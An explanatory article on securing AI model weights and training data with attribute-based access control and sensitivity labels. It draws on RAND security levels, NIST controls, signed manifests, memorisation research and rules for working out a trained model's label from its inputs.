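# Attribute-based access control and sensitivity labels for AI model weights and training data

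## What attribute-based access control is, and what it protects at an AI developer

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a method of deciding who may do what with a computer resource. Software checks facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances against written rules, and allows the request only if the rules permit that combination. The method was developed for documents, databases and web services, but it works just as well for the files that make up an AI model.

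Suppose a researcher at an AI developer asks to read a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, from a laptop. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities.) The company calls the model Atlas internally and has not released it. Before any data leaves storage, a system has to check whether the researcher works on Atlas, whether the company has approved them for material this sensitive, and whether the company manages the laptop. It may also have to check whether they need to read the file at all, since running the model might be enough for the job. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) makes each check by comparing recorded values.

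### The artifacts and the threat to them

An AI developer's artifacts include the many checkpoints saved during training, final weights, adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a finished model), optimizer state (the running values that let training resume after a stop), datasets, and the evaluation sets used to test the model. The harm from a leak varies a lot between them. A leaked evaluation set may no longer be a fair test, a leaked dataset may expose personal records or licensed text, and anyone who obtains leaked weights has the model itself.

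RAND, a US research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for guarding weights above all. Building a frontier model from scratch takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power; RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, the cost of which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also escapes any monitoring and usage limits the developer imposed.

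A company can't cancel a copied weight file the way it can cancel a stolen password, so it has to get decisions about access to weights right the first time. RAND counted one definite irreversible leak of a leading model and a second arguable one, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Weights are also easier to defend than the other secrets. They run to terabytes, so copying them in bulk is easy to notice, and most people who use a model never need to read the raw file. An architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it. RAND left training data out of scope because it often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, but acknowledged that its confidentiality matters. An ABAC system can cover both weights and training data, provided that each dataset and checkpoint carries a sensitivity label (a level plus a set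 of categories).

The same RAND report introduced the "SL" terms used in AI security. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to thwart, and gives a benchmark list of measures for each. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should thwart | Some of the measures on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Access control on sensitive assets, with a log |
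| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; software interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Hardware limits on output rate; encryption of weights while in use |
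| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. SL3 is the important step for access rules because it is the first level whose threat model includes the company's own staff. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. The experts it interviewed agreed about the risk but disagreed about how to address it. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested letting people work with a model through narrow interfaces that never give them the weights file.

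Access rules address only part of the threat. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups. Good rules address employees who ask for more access than their jobs require, and they limit how far an attacker gets with a stolen password. They don't stop an attacker who breaks the access-control software, finds a less protected copy of the weights or gets physical access to the machines. They also don't prevent distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, without needing its weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

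### The definition and its four inputs

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-162, gives the standard definition of ABAC. Under that definition, ABAC grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object. The decision depends on the attributes that the subject and the object have, on environment conditions, and on policies that refer to these facts. An attribute is a name with a value, such as project = atlas.

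That gives four inputs. The subject is whoever or whatever asks, and it need not be human: a device or an autonomous service counts, though some person or organisation must stand behind it. The object is the thing requested, which most other sources call the resource. The operation, or action, is what the subject wants to do, such as read, copy, delete or execute. Environment conditions are detectable facts that belong to neither the subject nor the resource, for instance the time or the current threat level. As a function:

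permit = f(subject, resource, action, environment)

The policy is *f*. For the Atlas checkpoint it might be:

```
permit if  action = read
      and  resource.project is one of subject.projects
      and  subject.clearance >= resource.level
      and  (device.managed = true  or  resource.level = 1)
```

A researcher who works on Atlas and has clearance 3 can download a level 3 Atlas checkpoint to a managed laptop. The same researcher can't download it to a personal laptop, but can use one to read level 1 Atlas material. If the researcher moves to another project, someone updates one staff record and the system denies the next request, without anyone having to check the permissions on every Atlas file.

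NIST's publications differ on whether the third input, the action, has attributes. Hu and colleagues hold that operations have none, because the only attribute an operation could have would be something like "operation = read". NIST's later catalogue of security controls refers to "action attributes". The rule above works either way. Including the action in the rule matters for weights because it lets a developer allow many people to run a model but very few to read its file.

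### The four components

Hu and colleagues divide attribute-based access control into four functional points. A **policy enforcement point (PEP)**, perhaps inside the storage service that holds the checkpoint, intercepts the researcher's request and later carries out the decision. The **policy decision point (PDP)** makes that decision by evaluating the rules that apply and resolving any conflict between them. It gets its facts from one or more **policy information points (PIPs)**, which in this example are a staff directory for projects and clearance, a device-management system for the laptop, and a store of labels for the checkpoint. People use the **policy administration point (PAP)** to write, test and debug the rules and put them into the repository.

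These points can run on one machine or on machines far apart. A company could run a single central PDP and place a PEP in front of every storage system, so that one rule about level 3 artifacts applies everywhere. But the rules aren't enforced on any route to the weights that lacks a PEP, and RAND's list of attacks includes "additional (less secure) copies" of data.

### Lists, roles and attributes

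The two older methods are access lists and roles. An access list names the people who may use a resource. The owner decides in advance who is on the list and must remove people later. Hu and colleagues point out that users accumulate privileges when owners forget to do this. Role-based access control gives permissions to roles, such as "Analyst", and then assigns people to those roles.

Roles work well until several conditions have to hold at once. A developer with 20 projects, 4 levels and 2 device states (managed or not) would have 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 roles if it created one for each combination, with names like "Atlas, level 3, managed device". Merging roles that grant the same permissions would reduce the count to 80 under the Atlas rule, but a designer would have to redo the merging whenever the rule changed. Separate roles for "Atlas" and "level 3" don't solve the problem either, because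 a person with two ordinary roles gets everything that either one grants, while the policy allows only what both grant.

The same policy can be written as one rule with five attributes: the subject's project and clearance, the resource's project and level, and the device's state. Adding a 21st project requires eight more roles in the role-based scheme and one more attribute value in the attribute-based scheme. If access must also depend on whether people are on site, the 160 roles become 320, while the attribute-based scheme gains a sixth attribute and another line in the rule. This growth in roles is usually called "role explosion".

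The comparison somewhat overstates ABAC's advantage. ABAC needs only one short rule here because the policy is regular, with the user's project always having to match the resource's project. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, point out that n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ possible combinations, so in the worst case ABAC may need 2ⁿ rules, just as role-based access control may need 2ⁿ roles. A developer whose every project has its own exceptions would move toward that worst case.

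A better defense of roles is that a role can itself be an attribute. Hu and colleagues accept this and treat both older methods as special cases of ABAC, since an access list tests only the attribute "identity" and a role system tests only the attribute "role". Kuhn and colleagues go further and recommend combining roles with attribute rules. Their example has ten yes-or-no attributes, of which four rarely change and six change often. Using only roles or only rules could require 1,024 of them. Basing roles on the four stable attributes and rules on the other six requires at most 16 roles and 64 rules.

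In the version they call role-centric, the rules can only take permissions away from what a role grants. The role then sets a ceiling that a reviewer can read off directly. Pure ABAC gives up that convenience, and finding out who can reach a given file becomes hard work. For an AI developer the mixture might mean stable roles for project and clearance, with device state checked at each request. More recent advice leans toward attributes: RAND's *Access Controls*, part of a guide to AI security, passes on a recommendation from the Open Web Application Security Project to prefer attribute-based or relationship-based control over roles "where appropriate". (Relationship-based control decides from the links between particular people and particular resources.)

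### From XACML to a NIST control

A standard language for such policies existed well before there was an agreed definition of ABAC. OASIS (2003), an industry standards consortium, ratified the Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) in February 2003, and Sun Microsystems released an open-source implementation at the same time. XACML provides a common format for rules and a procedure for evaluating them. OASIS has since drafted version 4.0. Seven years after ratification, Kuhn and colleagues wrote that ABAC still had no clear consensus model. Vendors were meanwhile selling "ABAC-like features", and NIST gave the resulting confusion among buyers as a reason for its guide, published in January 2014. The guide's only substantive correction, made in August 2019, added environment conditions to a diagram of the inputs to a decision.

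NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue from which US federal agencies and many companies pick their security requirements, also includes ABAC. Control AC-3(13), an optional extension of the general access enforcement control, AC-3, requires an organisation to enforce an attribute-based policy over defined subjects and objects. The organisation chooses the attributes, which for an AI developer could be project, level and device state. NIST says the policy can be discretionary, which allows people with access to pass it on, or mandatory, which does not. The mandatory form is the natural choice for weights.

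AC-3 is in the low, moderate and high baselines, the starting sets of controls for systems of different importance. AC-3(13), which covers ABAC, is "not part of any baseline", according to csf.tools' *AC-3*, so an organisation can meet all three baselines without using ABAC.

### What it costs

In a draft practice guide written after the 2014 document, NIST's cybersecurity centre observed that ABAC "adoption has been slow" despite the federal guidance. Cost is a likely reason, since Hu and colleagues warn that the expense of developing, deploying and maintaining ABAC across an enterprise may exceed its benefits in the long term. Organisations must pay to adapt existing applications as well as for the authorisation system, and maintaining attributes and policies may use up much of what they save by retiring their old controls.

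Under attribute-based access control, staff who are used to having broad access once they log in lose it. Hu and colleagues expect "unexpected but inevitable denials" to affect people doing critical work. At an AI developer, that could be an engineer locked out of a checkpoint while a training run is failing. Access decisions also take longer, since one request may need a policy from one service, attributes from several others, and a check that nobody has tampered with the label.

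ABAC also requires trusting more people. With an access list, the file's owner decides who can open it. Under ABAC, the decision depends on everyone who issues an attribute or writes a rule, so a careless edit to the staff directory can give the wrong person access to a checkpoint, just as a careless edit to the checkpoint's own permissions can.

They advise starting small, with resources that the organisation has already defined, controlled and documented. Weights fit that description better than most corporate data, at least at a developer that has followed RAND's SL2 recommendation to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. Training data is likely to be harder, because it tends to be scattered across many teams and stores, and someone has to find and label it before an access rule can apply.

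## Labelling checkpoints and datasets by sensitivity

The rule for the Atlas checkpoint compares a researcher's clearance with the checkpoint's level, so someone must first assign that level, and the system must be able to find it. A sensitivity label contains the level and a set of categories. Levels are ordered, so clearance for level 3 also covers levels 1 and 2. Permission for one category, such as one publisher's articles, doesn't cover any other, because categories have no order. To read a file, a person needs clearance at or above its level and permission for every category on its label.

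### What a label records and who sets it

NIST control AC-16, "Security and Privacy Attributes", distinguishes labels, which software reads, from markings, which people read. The folder name "atlas-SECRET-do-not-share" is a marking. It may make a careful employee hesitate, but a PDP that checks for a numeric level won't find one.

AC-16 requires an organisation to choose its attributes, define the permitted values of each, keep the attributes attached to the information in storage, in use and in transit, log every change, and review the attributes periodically. Defining the permitted values matters because teams may otherwise write the same level as "3", "L3" or "high", and a rule that compares numbers can use only the first.

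Optional extensions of AC-16 allow only authorised people, or programs acting on their behalf, to define attributes, attach them to files and change their values. Different people can hold each of these permissions. At an AI developer, the security team might define the sensitivity levels, the training software might label each checkpoint when saving it, and a project lead might be able to raise a label but not lower it.

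Lowering a label is riskier because it opens the file to more people. NIST describes a "regrading mechanism" for this, a trusted process that the organisation has validated and that does only this job. The release of Atlas would be a typical use. Once the responsible people had approved the change, the mechanism would lower the label on the final weights from level 3 to level 1 and leave every other file unchanged.

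CSF Tools' *AC-16* does not list the labelling control in the low, moderate or high baseline. The ABAC control isn't in any of them either, so both are optional.

### An illustrative four-level scheme

NIST leaves the choice of levels to each organisation. The scheme below is illustrative and does not come from any company or standard. It grades artifacts by how much harm would follow if an outsider obtained them.

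- Level 1 (released): anything the developer has published, such as open weights.
- Level 2 (internal): working material whose loss would be a nuisance but which the developer could replace.
- Level 3 (restricted): unreleased checkpoints, and data that a contract or privacy duty restricts.
- Level 4 (above threshold): weights of a model whose capabilities exceed a threshold set by the developer.

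A label can also carry project categories, such as project = atlas, and data-source categories, such as source = publisher-a. Suppose that Atlas is unreleased and that the developer's tests have placed it below the threshold. Its artifacts might then have these labels:

| Artifact | Level | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint, from the end of the main training run | 3 | project = atlas | It holds most of what the run paid for, and a thief could train it further for any purpose |
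| Checkpoint before safety training | 3 | project = atlas | It answers requests that the finished model refuses |
| Adapter | 3 | project = atlas | It supplies the finished behaviour to anyone who has the base weights, and is small enough to copy unnoticed |
| Quantised copy, with each weight rounded to fewer bits | 3 | project = atlas | It keeps most of the model's ability in a smaller file |
| Optimizer state | 3 | project = atlas | It helps a thief resume training, and in some setups includes a full-precision copy of the weights |
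| Licensed corpus | 3 | source = publisher-a | The contract limits who may use the text |
| User data | 3 | source = user-data | Conversations can identify people and expose private matters |
| Held-out evaluation set | 2 | source = held-out | A leak spoils the test, but the developer can write a new one |

If later tests put Atlas above the threshold, the first five artifacts move to level 4 and the datasets keep their current levels. The rules for inherited labels determine whether the base checkpoint should also carry "publisher-a" because it was trained on that publisher's text.

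Seven of the eight artifacts sit at level 3, so within this group the categories do most of the work. The evaluation set shows why they're needed. The people who most need to be kept away from it are the ones training the model, since a model that has seen the questions can no longer take a fair test. Those people have clearance 3 or 4, so no level would keep them out unless it also kept out the testers. A category that only the testers hold solves the problem. (An evaluation set that contained detailed questions about making weapons would belong at level 3 for its own sake.)

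Releasing a set of model files changes the label on those files, but not necessarily on related ones. If the developer published the finished Atlas weights, the checkpoint from before safety training would stay at level 3, because it would give the public the same abilities without the refusals. The difference between the two matters less after a release, since anyone with the finished weights can try to train the refusals away. If the developer published only the base weights, the adapter could become more sensitive, because it would be the only piece outsiders lacked.

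### How published schemes grade the same things

Level 4 follows the "covered models" designation in a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines covered models as frontier models that pass capability thresholds the organisation has designated as requiring SL5 protection. The draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from frontier labs.

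Each developer sets its own thresholds, so two companies could hold equally capable models and treat only one as covered. Some checkpoints will also pass the threshold before anyone knows it, because a training run that saves one every hour produces 168 a week, far more than anyone could put through a full set of capability tests. A cautious developer could label a whole run level 4 in advance, based on its forecast capability, and lower the label if test scores are low.

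Thiergart and colleagues also list other critical assets: AI research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use for distillation. The draft has a five-tier scale for staff but none for these assets. Its access-control section covers two-person approval and the flow of information between systems but leaves out AC-16. This version covers only requirements that take years to prepare, so the omission probably doesn't mean that they rejected labels.

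In the draft, a file's location partly serves as its label. Any system with direct access to covered weights has to operate inside an isolated "Weight Enclave", so a file's presence there already marks it as sensitive. NIST's text for AC-16 allows attributes to be attached to information implicitly, but a label implied by location is lost once the file leaves the enclave.

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five "insight security levels" for protecting the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems. Each level describes the defenses an organisation has against a certain class of attacker, whereas a file's level in the scheme above describes how much harm it would do if it leaked. Insight level 3 is the first to include formal data classification.

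They also suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 of the weights scale and its insights only at level 2, if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. This supports labelling training code and design documents separately from checkpoints. The separation can't be complete, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Labels also can't cover insights as fully as weights, because insights also leak through visible screens and through conversations, such as remarks at a conference, which file labels don't cover.

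US federal agencies rate information by the damage its loss would cause. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) sets three impact levels (low, moderate and high) and applies them separately to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For confidentiality, the impact is low if unauthorised disclosure could have a limited adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals, moderate if the effect could be serious, and high if it could be severe or catastrophic.

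Unlike the three separate ratings, the four-level scheme covers only confidentiality. Once the developer publishes the Atlas weights, their confidentiality rating drops to low, but their integrity rating may be high because a tampered copy in the official download location would reach every user. Level 1 should therefore mean only that anyone can read a file, and a separate attribute should control who can overwrite it.

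NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a revision to SP 800-60, outlines how to assign a rating. An organisation identifies the types of information on a system, gives each a provisional impact level, adjusts it for context, rates the system as a whole and documents the result. The draft illustrates context with three lists of names, addresses and phone numbers, one for newsletter subscribers, one for people who have filed for retirement benefits and one for undercover law-enforcement officers. A leak would do far more harm from some of these lists than from others. User data at an AI developer varies in the same way, so giving all of it one level is a simplification.

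The draft's proposed catalogue of information types draws only on a 2013 model of federal business and a register of controlled government information, so an AI developer would have to add its own entries for checkpoints and adapters. NIST has meanwhile released the appendices of the existing edition as a dataset, according to its *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026).

### Tying the label to the file

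A correct label helps only if the system can tell which file it belongs to. NIST calls this link "binding" and notes that its strength affects how far an organisation can trust automatic decisions and how many extra reviews it needs. A developer can keep the label in a database, a storage tag or a signed manifest.

A database entry is the simplest. A model registry or experiment tracker holds a row with the checkpoint's path and its label, and staff can search the rows and correct them. The weakness is that the label is only as trustworthy as the database. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, observe that experiment trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, which means that a reader can't verify who wrote an entry or whether someone has since altered it. (Their Atlas is a provenance framework from Intel Labs, unrelated to the example model.)

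A storage tag is a key and a value, such as level = 3, that the storage platform attaches to a file. A policy enforcement point (PEP) in the same platform can read the tag without consulting another system. Anyone who can edit the tag can change who gets access, so permission to edit it needs its own rule. The platform keeps the tag in its own records rather than in the file, so a copy downloaded to a laptop does not include it.

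A signed manifest relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents, and any change to the contents produces a different one. A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a piece of data and whether it has changed since. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out how the two work together for a model:

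1. Software computes a hash for each file in the model, including weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and puts the manifest into a standard form.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file.
4. Before use, a verifier checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

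With a sensitivity label added, a simplified manifest for Atlas might look like this:

```
model-00001.safetensors   sha256: 9f2c...
model-00002.safetensors   sha256: 41be...
config.json               sha256: c07a...
level: 3
project: atlas
signed by: atlas-training-pipeline
```

The signature covers the whole manifest, so nobody can change the 3 to a 1 without invalidating the signature. It is kept in a separate file because model formats keep multiplying, and CoSAI judged it impractical to adapt each one to hold a signature. C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where media came from, describes the same difficulty with datasets. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains that an image can carry its record inside the file, but existing text and binary datasets cannot.

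The two lines that hold the label are an addition to the format standardised by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional section for custom fields, with support planned for later. CoSAI also proposes signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". A sensitivity level would fit that form, but CoSAI's examples are test scores and model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users.

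The designers built these tools so that people who download a model can check that it is genuine. NVIDIA has signed all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Those models are published and would be level 1 here, so the best-known use of signing is on files whose confidentiality matters least. Signing is less developed for datasets. Maruseac and colleagues say the format can list datasets alongside weights, but *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, the open-source project whose tools the format uses, presents support for datasets as a future extension.

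Each way of holding a label fails under different conditions:

| Where the label is | Someone copies the file | Someone renames the file | Someone converts the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry, found by path | The copy has no entry | The entry points to a path that no longer exists | The new file has no entry |
| Database entry, found by hash | Lookup still works | Lookup still works | The new file has a new hash and no entry |
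| Storage tag | Depends on the storage service; a download loses the tag | Depends on the service, since some rename by copying and deleting | The new file has no tag unless the converting program adds one |
| Signed manifest | The label survives if the manifest goes too | The contents still match but the path doesn't | The hashes no longer match, and someone must sign again |

The manifest's signed statement pairs file paths with hashes, according to the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool that implements the format. If an engineer renames a weights file, a strict verifier won't find it under its old name and will report a failure. This is inconvenient but safe, because the failure blocks the file rather than exposing it.

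Conversion is the serious case because every method in the table fails when a model is converted, and AI developers constantly quantise models, merge adapters into base weights and change file formats. Even splitting the same weights into eight files instead of four changes every hash. CoSAI requires a fresh signature for each derived artifact, but that signature doesn't identify the original's label.

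The Intel framework can keep the connection through a chain of signed records. Software inside the pipeline hashes every artifact that goes in or comes out. After each step it signs a record of the step, which includes the hash of the record for each input. An auditor can therefore trace a quantised copy back to the base checkpoint and its label. The records would also help when a label changes. If a checkpoint moves from level 3 to level 4 after testing, looking up its hash in a database finds only exact copies, but searching the signed records could also find the quantised ones.

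There is little evidence that this works at scale. Spoczynski and colleagues report that the framework added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests, and that verification time grew in proportion to model size. Their case studies fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. They left distributed training, which every frontier model needs, to future work. Their tests were for tampering, and they did not try to carry sensitivity labels. A researcher who converts a checkpoint outside the monitored pipeline produces a file with no record.

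Hashing a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, which is too long to repeat for every request. Hashing many parts in parallel shortens the time. A developer could also verify the manifest when a file enters storage and again just before a program loads it, and rely on a stored label for the requests in between.

Labels must also survive movement between systems. NIST has a separate control for this, which is also absent from the low, moderate and high baselines (CSF Tools, *SC-16*). Both systems have to read the label the same way. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) tried this with two commercial products in *Data Classification Practices*, a NIST draft guide. One product wrote tags such as "low" and "high" into documents. The other read them and could translate them into a different scheme, with values such as "Restricted" and "Public". Somebody has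 to write the translation table, and an error in it would mislabel files as they move between systems.

### Wrong labels, missing labels and the default

Signatures don't make a label correct. If the training software signs a manifest that puts a level 4 checkpoint at level 2, the signature will still verify and the PDP will give too many people access. Setting a label too high is safer in the short run, but engineers who can't open files they need will ask for higher clearances. If the developer grants them freely, level 4 will no longer restrict access much.

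Manual labelling will produce both kinds of mistake. A 60-day run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 1,440 checkpoints, and a team that labelled 99% of them correctly would still mislabel about 14. Checkpoints suit automatic labelling because the training job already specifies its project, data and intended sensitivity level.

Commercial tools can label datasets by scanning their contents. Newhouse and colleagues gave several such tools the same 25,884 synthetic files, including documents, spreadsheets, emails, images, audio and zip archives. Each file contained none, some or all of twelve kinds of data, such as patient numbers, birth dates and passport numbers. One tool labelled 12,431 files "Privacy High" and 10,363 "Health Information High". Another was set up to treat all twelve kinds as "sensitive personal".

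Those counts don't show how accurate the tools are, because the project did not set out to check the labels for errors. The test set also contained no model weights. Scanning is unlikely to help with weights because they lack a recognisable pattern like that of a passport number, and a weights file is a long run of numbers that looks similar whether the model is harmless or dangerous. The three lists in NIST's guide suggest that scanning has limits even on text, since a tool that detects only names and phone numbers would give the newsletter subscribers and the undercover officers the same label.

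The system needs a default label for unlabelled files, and AC-16 doesn't prescribe one. A default of level 1 exposes every unlabelled file, while level 4 prevents leaks but locks most staff out of those files. A workable compromise is to label new files level 3 plus their creator's project, so that the project team can keep working and everyone else has to request access.

That compromise fails for an unlabelled copy of a level 4 checkpoint, which would drop to level 3. The developer can fix this by setting the default by storage location, so that any unlabelled file in a store that holds level 4 weights starts at level 4.

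A reader must hold every category on the label, so everyone passes this test when the label has no categories. Forgetting to record that a corpus came from publisher-a therefore removes a restriction. The remedy is to require an explicit value, such as source = none, and to refuse access when the field is empty.

A developer can label data from outside the company when it arrives. Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to stay in an isolated staging area until it passes screening. Their concern is malicious content, but a developer could also use the staging area for labelling and release a dataset only once it is labelled with a level and a source. Files that predate the scheme are harder to label because projects already depend on them. Applying a strict default to the whole archive on the first day could stop a training run, so a developer would do better to find and label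 the checkpoints and datasets in current use first.

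## Working out the label of a model from what went into it

A model's label has to come from its history (the data and earlier models that went into it) and from tests of what it can do, because nobody can label a weights file by reading its contents, the way they can label a dataset.

### Why the training data matters

Models can reproduce text from their training data, so a person who isn't allowed to open a dataset may still get parts of it out of a model. This is hard to measure because a good model can also guess the next words of a text it has never seen. To separate memorisation from guessing, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each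 passage. It completed the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 0.04% calculated from the newer ones. When it had to complete only 10 tokens, the figures were 7.54% and 1.84%, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

The average is low, but documents vary widely. Cooper and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 70B over whole books and compared each with a later book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the later book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. A memorised passage's probability can still be far too low for the text ever to appear in practice. With 100,000 attempts per passage, each starting from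 the preceding 50 tokens, someone could reliably recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

An attacker may need much less of the text to start from. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of four commercial models on 14 books. Most of the tests used only a passage from the start of the book as a prompt. One model output two entire novels almost verbatim.

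Famous novels are a poor stand-in for a partner company's source code, because they are copied and quoted all over the web and repetition makes memorisation more likely. But these tests can also understate the risk. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft position paper (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), points out that memorisation increases with model size, and that a model can disclose a confidential policy in paraphrase, which a search for exact text would miss.

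### The combination rule

The usual rule assumes that a model could reveal anything that went into it:

```
level      = highest level of any input
categories = all categories of all inputs (their union)
```

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the Atlas base model, labelled (3, {atlas}), on medical conversations labelled (2, {health}) and a partner's source code labelled (3, {partner-code}). The new model takes the highest level and all the categories of its inputs, so its label is (3, {atlas, health, partner-code}). This is the least restrictive label that still protects every input. Dropping "health", for instance, would let someone question the model about conversations they aren't allowed to open. Training in a different order, or twice on the same data, gives the same label.

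According to Bhatt and colleagues, a company may give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user is authorised to read every document used in the fine-tuning. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and with Australia, New Zealand and the UK, similarly advises that AI output should generally have the same classification as the input data. The rules for classified information are less developed. ISOO (2026), the US office that oversees classification, prohibits agency staff from entering classified material into AI systems not accredited for it, but its notice gives no rule for classifying a model trained on such material.

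The calculated label is only as reliable as the list of inputs. Signed records of each training step can supply that list, but producers may misstate what they used, a risk that Spoczynski and colleagues include in their threat model. If an input has no label, the calculation should stop, just as an access check should refuse a file whose category field is empty. A downloaded base model is harder to label because its training data may be unknown. NSA advises asking the model's developer for assurances about the data.

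It makes sense to run the calculation before training as well, so that the team knows who will be able to use the model and can leave out a dataset if a contract forbids the combination.

### When a model is more sensitive than its data

For weights, the combination rule gives only a lower bound on the level. A model trained entirely on public web pages has inputs at level 1, and the rule would let anyone download it. If the model's abilities exceed the developer's threshold, it belongs at level 4. The formula therefore needs another term:

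level = max(input levels, capability level)

In the four-level scheme, the capability level is 4 for a model above the threshold and 3 for any other unreleased checkpoint. Training data can therefore raise an unreleased model's level only if some of the data is at level 4. For most unreleased models, the capability level determines the label's level and the training data determines its categories.

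The capability level is a forecast until the developer can test the model. The developer also needs to retest it after fine-tuning, since even public data could give a level 3 model a capability that puts it over the threshold.

### How categories pile up

Each added category reduces the number of people who can use the model. Suppose a developer has 200 staff, and each person holds each category with probability 0.4, independently of the others. About 80 people hold a given category, and about 13 (200 × 0.4³) hold all three on the fine-tuned Atlas model. With five categories, the number falls to about two.

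Real permissions aren't independent. If the same 80 people held all three categories, nobody would lose access, and if the groups had little overlap, there might be no one who held all three. Large base models are the worst case because they draw on so many sources. Applied strictly, the rule would give the Atlas base checkpoint the "publisher-a" category and those of every other restricted source in its training data. Labelling it (3, {atlas}) assumes that someone has reviewed those categories and removed them.

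Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a simple version of their rule may leave a company with few or no eligible users. Their answer is to choose the data and the users together. They look for a set of documents and a set of people such that every person may read every document. Finding the best such pair is slow in large organisations, so they use a shortcut:

1. Take each distinct access list in the company as a candidate group of users.
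2. Collect all the documents that everyone in the group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Choose the pair with the most links, that is, the number of documents times the number of people.

If all 200 staff may read 1,000 documents and 80 of them may read another 500, a model for everyone scores 200,000 and a model for the 80 scores 120,000. The method picks the model for everyone and leaves out the 500 restricted documents, even if those were the reason for fine-tuning. An administrator can avoid this by naming the users first and having the software find the documents they may all read.

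Copilot Tuning, Microsoft's service for fine-tuning models on a company's own files, uses a version of this method. Microsoft's admin guide describes some limits to what carries over. The system copies the chosen files and records who had access to them at the time of tuning. Data-loss and retention policies on the originals don't apply to the copy, and the owner of the tuned agent can change who it is shared with at any time. An AI developer could have similar problems with labels. If it raises the medical conversations from level 2 to level 4, it also has to find every model trained on them and recalculate those models' labels.

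### Review, and who may lower a label

The combination rule never lowers a label, so each generation of models inherits every restriction of the one before. The remedy is to review the model and relabel it through a trusted regrading process like the one NIST describes.

The team that trained a model has the most to gain from a lower label, so it should supply evidence but not make the decision. In one workable arrangement, each category has an owner, such as the privacy team for "health" and the manager of the partner's contract for "partner-code", and only that owner can approve removing the category from a label. The security team would approve any change of level after seeing the capability tests. Each approval should apply to one identified file and record the reason, because later models will inherit the lowered label.

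For "health", the evidence might be an extraction test like the one Cooper and colleagues ran on Wikipedia. The developer would need similar records kept out of training, passages long enough to rule out guessing, and a limit on attempts set in advance. Such a test is better at justifying a category than at removing one because, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, a successful extraction is evidence that the data is in the model, but a failed one doesn't show that it's absent. For "partner-code", a test may be irrelevant, since a contract can restrict the model regardless of the result.

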